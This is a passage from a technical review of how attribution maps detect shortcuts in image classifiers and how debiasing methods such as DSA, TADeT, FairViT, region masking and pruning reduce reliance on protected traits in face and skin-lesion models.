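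Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, drop one patch at a time from a transformer's input, instead of filling it in, and record how far the probability of the correct category falls. An image of 196 patches takes 196 extra runs. Using hand-drawn boxes to mark the objects, they then divide the largest fall from dropping a patch outside the box by the largest fall from dropping one inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box, which may indicate a shortcut.

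The researchers applied this to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using three transformers with the same architecture but different training. The average ratio ranged from 0.35 to 0.68 on pictures that all three classified correctly, and from 0.83 to 0.94 on pictures that at least one got wrong. For misclassified pictures of small objects, it ranged from 1.38 to 1.63. By looking at high ratios, the researchers found watermarks, and people in sports photographs labeled with the ball's category.

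A high ratio does not prove that a classifier relies on a shortcut. Space bars had some of the highest ratios, but the rest of the keyboard is reasonable evidence that a picture shows a space bar. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the ratio against known shortcuts. They compared it with a similar ratio based on adding noise to the object or its surroundings, and in 60% to 80% of pictures both ratios gave the same result for whether the surroundings mattered more. The same test could check for reliance on a protected trait by replacing the box around the object with, for example, an outline of the skin.

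### Attention and influence

A vision transformer's attention weights can be used as an attribution map without extra computation, but they don't reliably show which patches affect the output. A weight only determines how much of a patch's content the model mixes in, and that content may not affect the output. Suppose the class token gives 90% of its attention to one patch and 10% to another. If their contents would add 0 and 5 to the score for "blond" at full weight, the result is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, all of it from the patch with 10% of the attention. In later layers, each position already contains a mixture of other patches, so the attention to a position doesn't show how much the model uses the pixels originally there.

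How closely attention weights agree with patch dropping depends on the model. Kang and colleagues recalculated their ratio from attention weights and compared it with the ratio from dropping patches. On correctly classified pictures, the correlation was 0.61 for a transformer trained with DINO, a method that needs no labels, but only about 0.3 for the other two models. Grad-CAM did no better, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.33. This comparison uses dropping single patches as the standard, although that method can also miss relevant regions.

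### From single pictures to groups of faces

*FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) averages Grad-CAM scores over many pictures, because a map of one picture shows little about how a classifier treats people in general. It divides every face picture into 19 regions, such as skin, hair, lips and earrings, calculates the average score of the pixels in each region, and then averages that result over all the pictures in which the region appears.

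In one experiment, researchers trained a gender classifier on FairFace images chosen so that race and gender were 99% correlated. When they tested it on a separate, racially balanced collection, FaceX highlighted the skin, and the most influential skin patches were strongly associated with dark-skinned people. Skin ranked only seventh for a gender classifier trained on FairFace without this selection, though that classifier was tested on different images. This suggests that the first classifier had learned to use skin colour as a stand-in for gender.

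Twelve further experiments paired gender or age with a single visible cue, again at 99%. The region showing the cue ranked between first and sixth, with an average rank of 2.25. Eyeglasses in a gender classifier ranked lowest, behind the eyes, eyebrows and nose. The lenses sit in front of the eyes, so a coarse map may not separate the two.

The results differed when two cues were each correlated with the target. One region had an average rank of 1.25 and the other 6.67. Sarridis and colleagues explain that a network tends to rely on the cue that is easier to learn if that cue is sufficient. They also caution that nobody knows which regions the classifiers relied on, so a low rank could equally mean that the map failed to highlight a cue the classifier used. In either case, the map is a poor guide for hiding every cue. A new classifier trained with only the top region covered could learn the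 other cue, which predicts the target just as well.

### Repeated and combined information

Scoring patches by removing them one at a time can miss a cue that appears in two patches, even if the classifier uses both. Let a and b each be 1 if their patch shows the cue and 0 otherwise, and let the output be a + b, capped at 1. If both patches show the cue, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each gets a score of zero. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem and suggests that the two patches should share the credit equally. A plain gradient map also gives both patches zero, because a slightly stronger cue would not raise the capped output.

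Integrated gradients do better here. As a and b rise together from 0, the output grows until each reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1, so each patch gets a score of 0.5. Shapley values give the same scores by adding the patches in every possible order and averaging each patch's effect. The first patch added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, and each patch comes first in half of the orders. Kang and colleagues note that dropping a single patch from the full picture corresponds to only one part of the Shapley value and leaves out interactions between patches. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires covering every subset of the patches, so researchers approximate them.

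Khakzar and colleagues devised a way to test how attribution methods handle repeated information without knowing what the network has learned. They start with an image of random noise and use an algorithm to adjust the pixels of two patches until either patch alone produces the same output as both together. A good attribution method should give the two patches similar scores.

Real pictures often seem to contain similar information about their category in several places. When Kang and colleagues removed the 20 most influential patches, the probability of the correct category fell by only 8 to 21 points on average, depending on the transformer. The remaining patches evidently contained most of the information needed to classify the picture.

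The patch classifier of De Coninck and colleagues handles repeated information well because it scores each patch independently. For the same reason, it fails on combined information, as in the XOR case, unless both cues fit inside one window. Dropping patches from a trained model handles combined information well but repeated information poorly. If the model has learned to compare two patches, it can't predict the trait when either is missing, so both get high scores.

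In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built pictures of this kind to test attribution methods. Each picture contains a T shape and an L shape, each either added to a noisy background or subtracted from it. The category depends only on whether both shapes have the same sign. They ran sixteen methods on this task and three others, and knew which pixels were important in all four. Popular methods often failed to beat random scores or an edge detector that did not use the model.

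A common error was to assign importance to background pixels that were not statistically related to the category. A model may still use such pixels to cancel noise. Clark and colleagues count this as a false positive because the pixels don't predict the category on their own. That standard is too narrow for hiding a trait, because it would also exclude a background wall that helps a model judge skin colour.

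### How far attribution maps can be trusted

Maps are much less useful when the user hasn't been told which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs to which they had added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as an artificial cue. They confirmed that adding the cue to a new picture usually switched a network's answer to the category associated with that cue. They also trained normal networks that did not respond to the cue.

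When the tag was in the picture, the maps generally highlighted it, both for networks that used it and for normal networks. The researchers measured how similar each map was to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dog photographs mapped with plain gradients, the similarity was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it. A conspicuous object can therefore be highlighted without affecting the prediction. The methods had difficulty revealing the blurred background at all, so they may also miss traits that correlate with lighting or picture quality.

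Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who saw gradient-based maps of a network that relied on the artificial cue gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. Those who saw no explanation gave it a median of 4. The maps therefore made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network.

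*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that the maps do contain significant information about unknown shortcuts. The two findings are compatible, since a statistical comparison of many maps may detect differences that a person looking at a few of them would miss. A developer could not use that comparison alone to decide which pixels to hide.

Tests of the maps also have weaknesses. A common test removes the highest-scoring regions and checks how quickly the prediction changes. Jain and colleagues ran it on a convolutional network and found that random maps did about as well as the network's own, because blacking out patches disrupted the predictions wherever the patches were. When they used a transformer and dropped the patches instead of blacking them out, the transformer's own map clearly beat the random one. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast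 scans, adds that the results of such tests depend on the size of the removed regions, what replaces them, and whether researchers track the predicted category or the correct one. An uncooperative developer could also make the maps unreliable on purpose. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a model to do this.

### Measuring debiasing by changes in the map

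Some researchers use attribution maps to judge whether a fairness method has worked. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps* (2025), Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues trained a network to recognise smiles in CelebA pictures. They selected the pictures so that smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie, which they treated as the protected attribute because it is a proxy for being male. They then applied several fairness methods and compared the maps from before and after within a rectangle around the necktie area.

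Four measures are used to assess the rectangle: the share of the whole map's score that falls inside it, the average drop in score per pixel there, the fraction of pixels whose score fell, and a statistical test of whether the average drop across many pictures is greater than zero.

These measures can disagree. Suppose the rectangle contains four pixels with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the scores across the whole map total 50. After debiasing, the four scores are 2, 1, 1 and 2, and the total is 30. The rectangle's average score has dropped by 1 and three quarters of its pixels have lower scores, which suggests improvement, but its share of the total is still 20%. Scores have fallen across the map as a whole, perhaps only because the network is less confident.

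Negative scores are another complication. In smiling people with neckties, the necktie area had strongly negative scores, so it counted against "smiling". If debiasing changed a pixel's score from −5 to 0, the network would rely on that pixel less, but the formulas would count this as an increase of 5.

Sztukiewicz and colleagues found that fine-tuning for fairness moved scores away from the necktie. So did ClArC, a family of methods that suppress an unwanted concept inside the network. Although ClArC has no fairness objective, it also reduced the equalised odds gap, with some loss of accuracy. They conclude that fairer predictions and lower scores in the region go together, whether a method targets fairness or the unwanted concept.

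Threshold optimisation, which follows the work of Hardt and colleagues, narrows the equalised odds gap by adjusting the cut-offs that turn a network's scores into decisions. It does not alter the network, so the maps stayed the same in the experiments. An unchanged map therefore does not show that a fairness method has failed.

A changed map does not show that debiasing has succeeded. After a debiasing method called FLAC reduced a gender classifier's reliance on blond hair, FaceX gave lower scores to hair and eyebrows, but Sarridis and colleagues note that other biases might remain. In *Global Saliency* (2019), training on photographs of skin lesions in which ink marks were unrelated to the diagnosis lowered the scores on the ink, but the paper warns that bias could persist without showing up in the maps.

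*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses the term "correlation laundering" for cases where proxies absorb the importance of a protected trait, so that discrimination looks like reliance on neutral features. In the earlier example of repeated information, if a classifier switched from patch A to its imperfect copy B, A's score would fall to zero, but the classifier's demographic parity gap would shrink by only a fifth.

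## Disturbing trait-linked patches while training vision transformers

After locating the patches that encode a trait, a developer must decide where in the network to remove them. In a vision transformer, the developer can drop or overwrite the patches before the first layer, stop other patches from attending to them in each attention step, or delete their contents after a later layer. Late deletion often fails because earlier layers have already copied the contents elsewhere.

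Suppose the mouth patch contains the value 1 if a person wears lipstick and 0 otherwise, and the cheek patch starts at 0 for everyone. If the cheek patch gives 10% of its attention to the mouth in the first layer, its value becomes 0.1 for lipstick wearers and stays 0 for everyone else. Deleting the mouth patch after this layer doesn't remove the information, because a later layer can recover the original value by multiplying the cheek's value by ten. In a real network, other content may obscure such a small difference, but each patch contains many numbers and can pick up the information over several layers.

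*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measured this mixing in a transformer for text, which processes pieces of text much as a vision transformer processes patches. Mixing was strong from the third layer on. In the last two layers, 30% of positions drew more on another piece of text than on the one originally there.

### Early and late masks

To block a patch inside attention, software has to change how the network computes its attention weights. Each layer multiplies every patch's list of numbers by three learned matrices, which gives the patch a query, a key and a value. The query of patch i and the key of patch j determine how much of j's value flows into i. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* adds a matrix M to this calculation:

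attention output = softmax(QKᵀ / √D + M) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all patches, and D is the length of a key. The entry of M for patches i and j is 0 if both are visible and −∞ if either is hidden. The softmax function replaces each score z with e^z and divides by the total of these values, so a score of −∞ gives a weight of zero. A patch that would have divided its attention equally among two visible patches and a hidden one now gives 50% to each visible patch. Applying the formula in every layer has the same effect as dropping the hidden patches.

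Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, compared early and late masks on photographs of 200 bird species. A separate network outlined each bird. The early mask blacked out the background pixels, and the late mask set the features at background positions to zero after the last layer. The researchers trained either only the final classification layer ("frozen") or the whole network ("fine-tuned"), then tested the classifiers on birds pasted onto new backgrounds.

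| Accuracy on new backgrounds | No mask | Late mask | Early mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, frozen | 66.0% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Vision transformer, frozen | 76.6% | 76.6% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network, fine-tuned | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.0% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 68.4% | 74.8% | 88.8% |

In the frozen convolutional network, the late mask worked almost as well as the early one. The researchers suggest this is because the network's late features still correspond closely to the image areas at the same positions. In the frozen transformer, the late mask made no difference. Fine-tuning the transformer without a mask made it worse on new backgrounds, probably because it had more opportunity to learn the old ones.

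Late masks did better when the fine-tuned transformer's classification layer used only the average of the patch features, without the class token. In that configuration, a late mask raised accuracy from 67.7% to 84.5%, compared with 89.2% for an early mask. A likely reason is that the class token collects information from the whole image, and masking the patches late does not remove that information from the token.

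A mask also works better when it is strict. *Two-stage Vision Transformers* tested a classifier for cats and dogs on misleading backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an early mask that hid patches completely, 86.3% with a soft mask that left them a small weight, and 75.5% with a late mask, so timing mattered more than strictness in this test.

These experiments hid backgrounds, which are easier to outline than the facial cues for gender. The black fill also left each bird's silhouette visible, which is harmless only because the bird is what the classifier is meant to identify.

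### How Debiased Self-Attention works

Debiased Self-Attention (DSA), which Qiang and colleagues presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, changes the input only during training. It copies each training picture, disturbs a few patches in the copy, and trains the classifier on both versions. Training requires labels for the protected trait, but the finished classifier does not.

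The main experiment uses CelebA, with hair colour as the target and gender as the trait. The paper describes the hair labels as "gray or not gray", so its results are not directly comparable with those for blond hair. The classifier is a small vision transformer that splits each image into 196 patches.

DSA begins with a "bias-only" model, which should predict gender but not hair colour. It has a feature extractor and two small output networks, one for each prediction. Its loss is

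L_B = L_S − L_T

where L_S is the cross-entropy of the gender prediction and L_T that of the hair-colour prediction. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. It is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 2.30 if it is 10%. Lowering L_B therefore means predicting gender well and hair colour badly.

Taken literally, this loss would reward confidently wrong answers about hair colour. The features would still encode hair colour, because anyone could recover it by reversing the answers. Qiang and colleagues also use gradient reversal, which in its standard form avoids this problem. The output network for hair colour learns to predict it correctly, but the software flips the sign of the gradient before passing it back to the extractor, so the extractor's weights change to make hair colour harder to predict. The resulting features are meant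 to reflect eye shadow and lipstick but not hair colour. The separation cannot be complete if the trait and the target are correlated.

Next, DSA chooses which patches to disturb. A transformer layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads. For each patch j in a layer, the software adds up the attention that j receives from every patch i in every head h:

t_j = Σ_h Σ_i a_j(h, i)

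It selects the k patches with the highest totals. Suppose there are three patches and one head, and the patches distribute their attention like this:

| | To patch 1 | To patch 2 | To patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From patch 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| From patch 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| From patch 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total received | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

With k = 1, the software would select patch 2 based on attention weights alone, although these are an unreliable guide to what affects a model's output.

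The software then adds a pattern E to the selected patches and adjusts it step by step to increase

L_S(X′, s) − L_T(X′, y) + α Σ L_Attn(X′, p)

where X′ is the disturbed picture, s the person's gender, y their hair colour and p the selected patch. The first term grows as the bias-only model's gender prediction gets worse. The second favours patterns that do not harm its prediction of hair colour. L_Attn is the attention that the patch receives in one layer, and the sum runs over all layers, so the third term favours patterns that attract attention. Its weight α is 0.5.

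The first and third terms can call for conflicting changes to the pattern. If the gender term's gradient is (1, 0) and the attention term's gradient is (−1, 2), the −1 opposes the gender term. A technique called PCGrad removes the conflicting part of the attention gradient, leaving (0, 2).

Unlike a blank patch, a disturbed patch can still encode gender. The pattern pushes the bias-only model towards the wrong gender, and if it succeeded for everyone, the patch would encode gender with the labels reversed. A different network might also recognise the original lipstick under the pattern. DSA can still weaken the shortcut because the classifier trains on the original and disturbed versions of each picture with the same hair-colour label, so the cues in the patch no longer have a consistent relationship with hair colour.

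The last component, the alignment term L_A, penalises differences between the classifier's attention weights on the two versions. Of three distance measures, the one that worked best scales each list of attention weights to length 1 and then measures the distance between them:

L_A = ½ Σ_j ‖ A_j(x) / ‖A_j(x)‖ − A_j(x′) / ‖A_j(x′)‖ ‖

Here A(x) and A(x′) are the weights for the original and the disturbed picture, j runs over the pairs being compared, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list. The full loss for the final classifier is

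L = λ₁ L_CE(x, y) + λ₂ L_CE(x′, y) + λ₃ L_A

L_CE is the cross-entropy of the hair-colour prediction, first on the original picture and then on the disturbed one. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are 1, 1 and 0.5.

The alignment term makes the classifier's attention less sensitive to what the disturbed patches contain, but it doesn't require that attention to be low. It wouldn't penalize a classifier that gave the mouth patch 40% of its attention in both versions. The term also doesn't constrain the values, so the information passed on from the patch can still differ between people with and without lipstick.

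### Results on hair colour and gender

In their main version, Qiang and colleagues disturbed 3 of the 196 patches, about 1.5% of the picture. They also tested other numbers of patches and versions without parts of the loss. A simpler baseline, called attention masking, masked the three patches that received the most attention in the bias-only model.

| | Equalised odds gap | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
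|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated transformer | 0.2763 | 0.3185 | 90.25% |
| DSA, k = 3 | 0.2558 | 0.2337 | 90.95% |
| DSA, k = 1 | 0.2946 | 0.3075 | 90.61% |
| DSA, k = 5 | 0.2776 | 0.2560 | 88.55% |
| DSA without alignment term | 0.2934 | 0.2865 | 89.91% |
| DSA without loss on disturbed pictures | 0.2641 | 0.2503 | 88.54% |
| DSA without loss on original pictures | 0.2754 | 0.2541 | 88.32% |
| Attention masking, k = 3 | 0.2877 | 0.2621 | 90.35% |

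The main version reduced the equalised odds gap by 2 percentage points, or 7%, and the reported parity gap by 8.5 points, or 27%. Overall accuracy rose slightly.

The method is sensitive to its settings. Disturbing one or five patches produced a larger equalised odds gap than no treatment. Qiang and colleagues suggest that one patch is too few to cover the gender cues and that five risk covering the hair. Halving the weight of the loss on disturbed pictures also raised the gap above the untreated level, to 0.2843. The tables give no measure of variation between training runs, so chance may account for part of a 2-point improvement.

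The alignment term seems to matter more than the disturbed pictures. Without it, the equalised odds gap was 0.2934, worse than no treatment and close to the 0.2877 of attention masking. Qiang and colleagues say attention masking is weak because attention weights are insufficient to capture a feature's importance. But DSA also uses attention weights to select its patches, so this cannot fully explain the difference between the two methods.

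The choice of network had a far larger effect than DSA. On the same task, DeiT, a related type of transformer, had an equalised odds gap of 0.0743 without DSA and 0.0674 with it. In the larger ViT-B, DSA reduced the gap from 0.2984 to 0.2424. DSA was also tested on bFFHQ, a set of face pictures in which most of the young people are women and most of the older people are men. With age as the target, it reduced the gap from 0.3214 to 0.2651 and raised accuracy from 75.9% to 78.8%.

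### Problems with the parity figures

The paper's demographic parity figures are less reliable than they look. The paper also reports the difference in balanced accuracy, which is half the absolute difference between the groups' sums of true positive and true negative rates. This difference and the equalised odds gap together give the distance between the groups' true positive rates and the distance between their false positive rates. One distance is the sum of the two measures, and the other is the equalised odds gap minus the balanced accuracy difference.

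For the untreated transformer, the calculation gives 0.2763 + 0.0422 = 0.3185 and 0.2763 − 0.0422 = 0.2341. The published parity gap is also 0.3185. Seven of the eight methods in the main CelebA comparison match in this way to within 0.0001, all except DSA. A true parity gap also depends on how common the hair colour is in each group, so seven matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The parity column probably contains the difference in one of the two rates instead.

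Elsewhere, the paper reports "statistical parity", another name for demographic parity, for the same task. There, DSA lowers the gap from 0.6057 to 0.5947, or by 2% instead of 27%. The paper therefore gives weak support for the claim that DSA substantially improves demographic parity on CelebA.

The results on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the target is the type of bird and the background stands in for the trait, also have a problem. By the paper's definitions, the difference in balanced accuracy cannot exceed the equalised odds gap. But for the untreated transformer, the paper reports a difference of 0.0841 and a gap of 0.0209, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or follow a different definition.

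### What DSA hides from the classifier

At test time, the classifier receives the whole image, including gender cues such as lipstick. DSA can reduce the classifier's reliance on these cues but doesn't rule it out. The data processing inequality gives no useful guarantee here because the full image usually reveals gender.

The assumption that trait and target features can be separated also influenced the choice of task. Qiang and colleagues write that hair overlaps less with gender cues in face pictures, so the attack can change gender-related patches without obscuring the hair. But hair is also evidence of gender, and a method that leaves the hair intact keeps that evidence. The assumption would be harder to defend for a target such as smiling, because the mouth can also show lipstick, which is a gender cue.

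The paper evaluates the debiased classifier using fairness gaps, accuracy, and attention maps in which the hair receives more attention and the eye shadow less. It does not measure leakage with a probe. A probe trained on the class token before and after DSA could have tested whether the classifier's internal representation contained less information about gender. Without one, the smaller gap could mean either that the classifier encodes gender less strongly or that it encodes gender just as strongly but uses it less. The paper also does not report how accurately the bias-only model predicts gender from pictures with three disturbed patches, which would show whether the disturbance works even on the model it was designed for.

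### TADeT aligns queries between groups

An earlier method for vision transformers, TADeT, changes how patches distribute their attention without selecting or masking any image region. Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Mitigating Bias in Visual Transformers via Targeted Alignment* that the average queries in the last layer differed more between groups than the average keys. TADeT trains the network to make the two groups' queries more alike.

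TADeT adds two terms to the usual loss. In the first, a small adversary network learns to predict the trait from the class token's query, while the transformer learns to make that prediction fail. The second penalises the distance between the average patch queries of the two groups. Both terms compare only people with the same target label, such as smiling people with and without high cheekbones. This avoids pushing smiling and unsmiling faces together just because they belong to different groups.

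In that example, the researchers used high cheekbones as the protected trait because it produced the largest equalised odds gap (the difference in error rates between groups) among CelebA's attributes. Among smiling people, TADeT reduced the distance between the groups' average queries from 5.82 to 0.01 in one channel of one attention head, but the equalised odds gap fell only from 15.9 to 14.8 percentage points.

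Equal averages don't imply equal distributions. If a number in the query is always 0 in one group and is −1 or 1 equally often in the other, both averages are 0, but the number still identifies the group every time. The adversary should detect some of these differences, but it receives only the class token's query. The values and the earlier layers can also carry information about the trait without affecting the average query.

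When Sudhakar and colleagues tested the parts of TADeT separately, the adversary alone gave an equalised odds gap of 14.3 points, slightly better than the complete method, but the second term reduced the difference in balanced accuracy from 3.0 to 2.4 points. An adversary applied to the network's final features, with the same separation by target label, gave an equalised odds gap of 14.6 points, so there is little evidence that queries are a uniquely good place to intervene.

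TADeT also reduced the gap modestly on the two other tasks in the paper. With wavy hair as the target, the gap fell from 19.8 to 18.6 points for gender and from 19.7 to 17.3 for wearing lipstick, while accuracy rose by more than a point both times. The DSA paper's hair-colour results for TADeT come from Qiang and colleagues' own implementation, which had an equalised odds gap of 0.2850, slightly worse than the untreated transformer's.

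### FairViT uses the same mask for everyone

In *FairViT* (Tian, Du and Shen, 2024), a "mask" is an array of learned numbers that multiplies the output of attention, rather than a hidden region of the image. Each number scales one channel at one patch position, so a mask could in principle mute part of the picture, but it can also amplify that part or reverse the sign of its values.

The researchers divide the training pictures into ten parts, five for each group. Every attention head has one mask Mᵢ and one weight ςᵢ for each part, and multiplies its output by the weighted sum

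M̃ = ς₁M₁ + ς₂M₂ + … + ς₁₀M₁₀

All mask entries start at 0.05 and all weights at 2, so every entry of the sum is 10 × 2 × 0.05 = 1 and has no effect at first. During training, a picture from part 3 updates only M₃ and ς₃, but its prediction uses the whole sum. The finished classifier also applies the whole sum to every picture, because it isn't given the person's group.

The sum is therefore the same for every person, so it cannot adjust to where the lips or hair appear in each picture. It also acts after attention has mixed the patches. Group membership affects only which part of the sum a training picture updates. The loss combines cross-entropy with a "distance loss" meant to increase the correct answer's score relative to the others, and it has no fairness term.

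FairViT nevertheless improved both accuracy and fairness in the researchers' tests. With attractiveness as the target and gender as the trait, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 84.0% and the equal opportunity gap fell from 14.4 to 1.2 percentage points. Equal opportunity compares only the true positive rates, so this gap can't be compared with DSA's equalised odds gap, although both papers abbreviate their measure as "EO". The demographic parity gap fell much less, from 32.5 to 28.4 points.

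A later comparison found smaller fairness gains from FairViT. For predicting smiling with gender as the protected trait, Tian and colleagues report that the equal opportunity gap fell from 4.9 to 1.5 points and the parity gap from 14.9 to 12.1. Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *FairNVT*, reran FairViT on that task and measured drops from 6.9 to 3.8 and from 16.4 to 15.7. They probed only their own method for leakage, so their results do not show whether FairViT removes information about gender.

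Tian and colleagues could not compare FairViT directly with DSA because DSA's code was not public at the time. FairViT's results provide little evidence about whether removing trait-encoding regions works, because its mechanism has no explicit fairness objective and hides no identifiable part of the image.

### Separate attention for each group

*Fair Facial Attribute Recognition via Group-Decoupled Vision Transformer with Mask-Guided Correlation Suppression* (Huang, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) combines region masking with a step that explicitly uses the trait. A small pretrained network sorts pictures into four groups by trait and target, such as long-haired women and short-haired men. Each group has its own query parameters, while all groups share the keys and values. The model then blends this group attention with ordinary attention.

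Some groups are too small to train their own parameters well, so the researchers reassign 5% of the pictures from a large group to the smaller group with the same target, for example from long-haired women to long-haired men. Reassigning 50% instead of 5% raised the equalised odds gap on hair colour and gender from 0.117 to 0.461.

The masking works in two stages. The first trains a model with the same loss as DSA's bias-only model and masks the regions that receive high attention across its layers. The mask applies to the model's intermediate features, after the patches have exchanged information. The second stage fuses these masked features with the unmasked features of a new model:

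fused features = w₁ × unmasked features + w₂ × masked features

The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on an estimate of how much information each set of features shares with the class token. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the two sets are identical except for the mask. A feature value of 8 then stays at 8 outside the masked region and becomes 4 inside it. This reduces the region's influence, but a later layer could double the value and undo the change.

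The final model is trained to predict gender as well as hair colour. Its training loss is the sum of the cross-entropy losses for the two predictions.

Huang and colleagues report much larger improvements than Qiang and colleagues. On CelebA hair colour, their full method had an equalised odds gap of 0.117 and an accuracy of 92.3%, compared with 0.256 and 90.95% for DSA. Group attention without the masking stages had a gap of 0.188, so much of the improvement came from treating the groups differently. A classifier can use the trait and still have a small equalised odds gap.

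The comparison may not be entirely fair. The figure for the untreated transformer, 0.2763, matches the one in the DSA paper, so it was probably copied from there. That transformer was a small model trained from scratch, whereas Huang and colleagues used a design similar to the larger ViT-B and a different training procedure. Some of the improvement could come from these differences, especially since an untreated DeiT already had a gap of only 0.0743 in the DSA paper.

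Huang and colleagues' pictures of the masks also cast doubt on the assumption that gender and hair colour occupy different regions. When they trained the first-stage model only to predict gender, the mask tended to cover the hair. When they added the term that penalises good predictions of hair colour, the mask moved mostly to other parts of the picture. The second mask preserves hair colour, the target, but leaves visible a region that the first model had used to recognise gender.

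## Hiding the surrounding skin in skin-lesion classifiers

Pictures of moles look much better suited to region removal than pictures used to classify hair colour, where the classifier needs the same hair that reveals gender. A skin-lesion classifier has to judge the lesion, while the healthy skin around it shows the patient's skin colour. *Achieve Fairness without Demographics for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds on this division by splitting a network's features into a disease part and a skin part and training the network to distinguish diseases by the disease part alone. Lesions are also easy to outline, and one public collection from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) includes an outline for each of its 2,594 lesions.

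The surrounding skin may reveal less about skin colour than this suggests. The ISIC pictures are dermoscopic, meaning they were taken through a lighted magnifier held close to the skin. Njih, Fodjo and colleagues (2026), in *MIFR*, reported no fairness figures for a large ISIC collection because they considered skin tone too hard to estimate from such pictures. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, tried to sort dermoscopic pictures by skin tone with the ITA formula and gave up. Many of the "dark" pictures were dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion itself.

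Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) caution in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* that the surrounding skin may contain legitimate context for the diagnosis.

### Diagnosis without the lesion

An earlier experiment tested how much a classifier can learn from everything except the lesion. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained a convolutional network to separate melanomas from benign lesions on the 2,594 ISIC pictures. They hid more and more of each picture, training and testing a new network at every stage. They first blacked out the lesion, which left its outline visible, then covered it with a black box, and finally enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the picture.

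In the 2020 follow-up, Bissoto and colleagues repeated all four tests with neutral surroundings. They replaced every pixel outside the lesion with the corresponding pixel of an average training picture. The table gives the AUC for both series:

| | Original surroundings | Neutral surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion visible | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
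| Black box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Black box over about 70% of the picture | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With most of the picture covered, the network still reached an AUC of 0.711. A network the researchers trained on completely black pictures scored 0.50, no better than guessing. They also note that 157 German dermatologists had an AUC of 0.67 in a separate study, but that comparison is loose because the dermatologists judged 100 other pictures with a different mix of lesions.

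Some of the network's success came from the mask itself. The black box varied with the lesion's size and position, so it revealed both. With neutral surroundings, the box was almost the only thing that differed between pictures, yet the AUC was still 0.67. Size is a warning sign, since melanomas are usually more than 6 millimetres across. But the pictures have no common scale, so a lesion's size in a picture doesn't reliably show its actual size.

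The original surroundings added another 0.10 to 0.11 in the two tests with a box. Bissoto and colleagues suspected artefacts and labelled seven kinds by hand: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and adhesive patches. None of them correlated strongly with the diagnosis. The network may have combined many weak cues, as the majority vote of 101 patches did in the earlier example. The researchers think the network more likely picked up differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see. A developer cannot outline such differences. Hair, bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion, where a background mask doesn't cover them.

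Hiding the lesion's surroundings lowered the network's AUC from 0.863 to 0.815 on ISIC pictures and from 0.835 to 0.771 on the Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. The drop on the Atlas suggests that the network lost more than shortcuts peculiar to ISIC, since losing only those shouldn't have hurt its performance on other pictures. This doesn't prove that the skin contains useful medical information, because the two collections may share some shortcuts and the program that drew the Atlas outlines made some errors.

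Both studies show that classifiers use the area around a lesion, which is a reason to hide that area. Neither study measured skin tone, so they don't show that classifiers use it.

### Pruning by skewness

Some researchers leave the picture alone and delete parts of the trained network instead, which is known as pruning. Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning*, delete the parts that appear to respond to skin. They identify these by skewness, a measure of how lopsided a set of numbers is:

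skewness = average of ((x − mean) / standard deviation)³

Suppose a channel's grid of responses has ten positions, and the lesion occupies one of them. A channel that responds only to the lesion might give nine values of 0 and one of 10, which have a skewness of 2.67. A channel that responds only to skin would give nine values of 10 and one of 0, with a skewness of −2.67. Paxton and colleagues calculate each channel's skewness on every validation picture and keep the channels whose median skewness is above zero.

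This rule needs no skin-tone labels and little computation, but it measures how much of the picture a channel responds to without identifying what the channel detects. A channel that detects rulers or ink would also have positive skewness, so the rule would keep it. The rule would delete a channel that responds equally to light and dark skin, even though that channel contains no information about skin colour. If a lesion's own colours vary with the patient's skin tone, a channel that responds to the lesion can still encode that tone.

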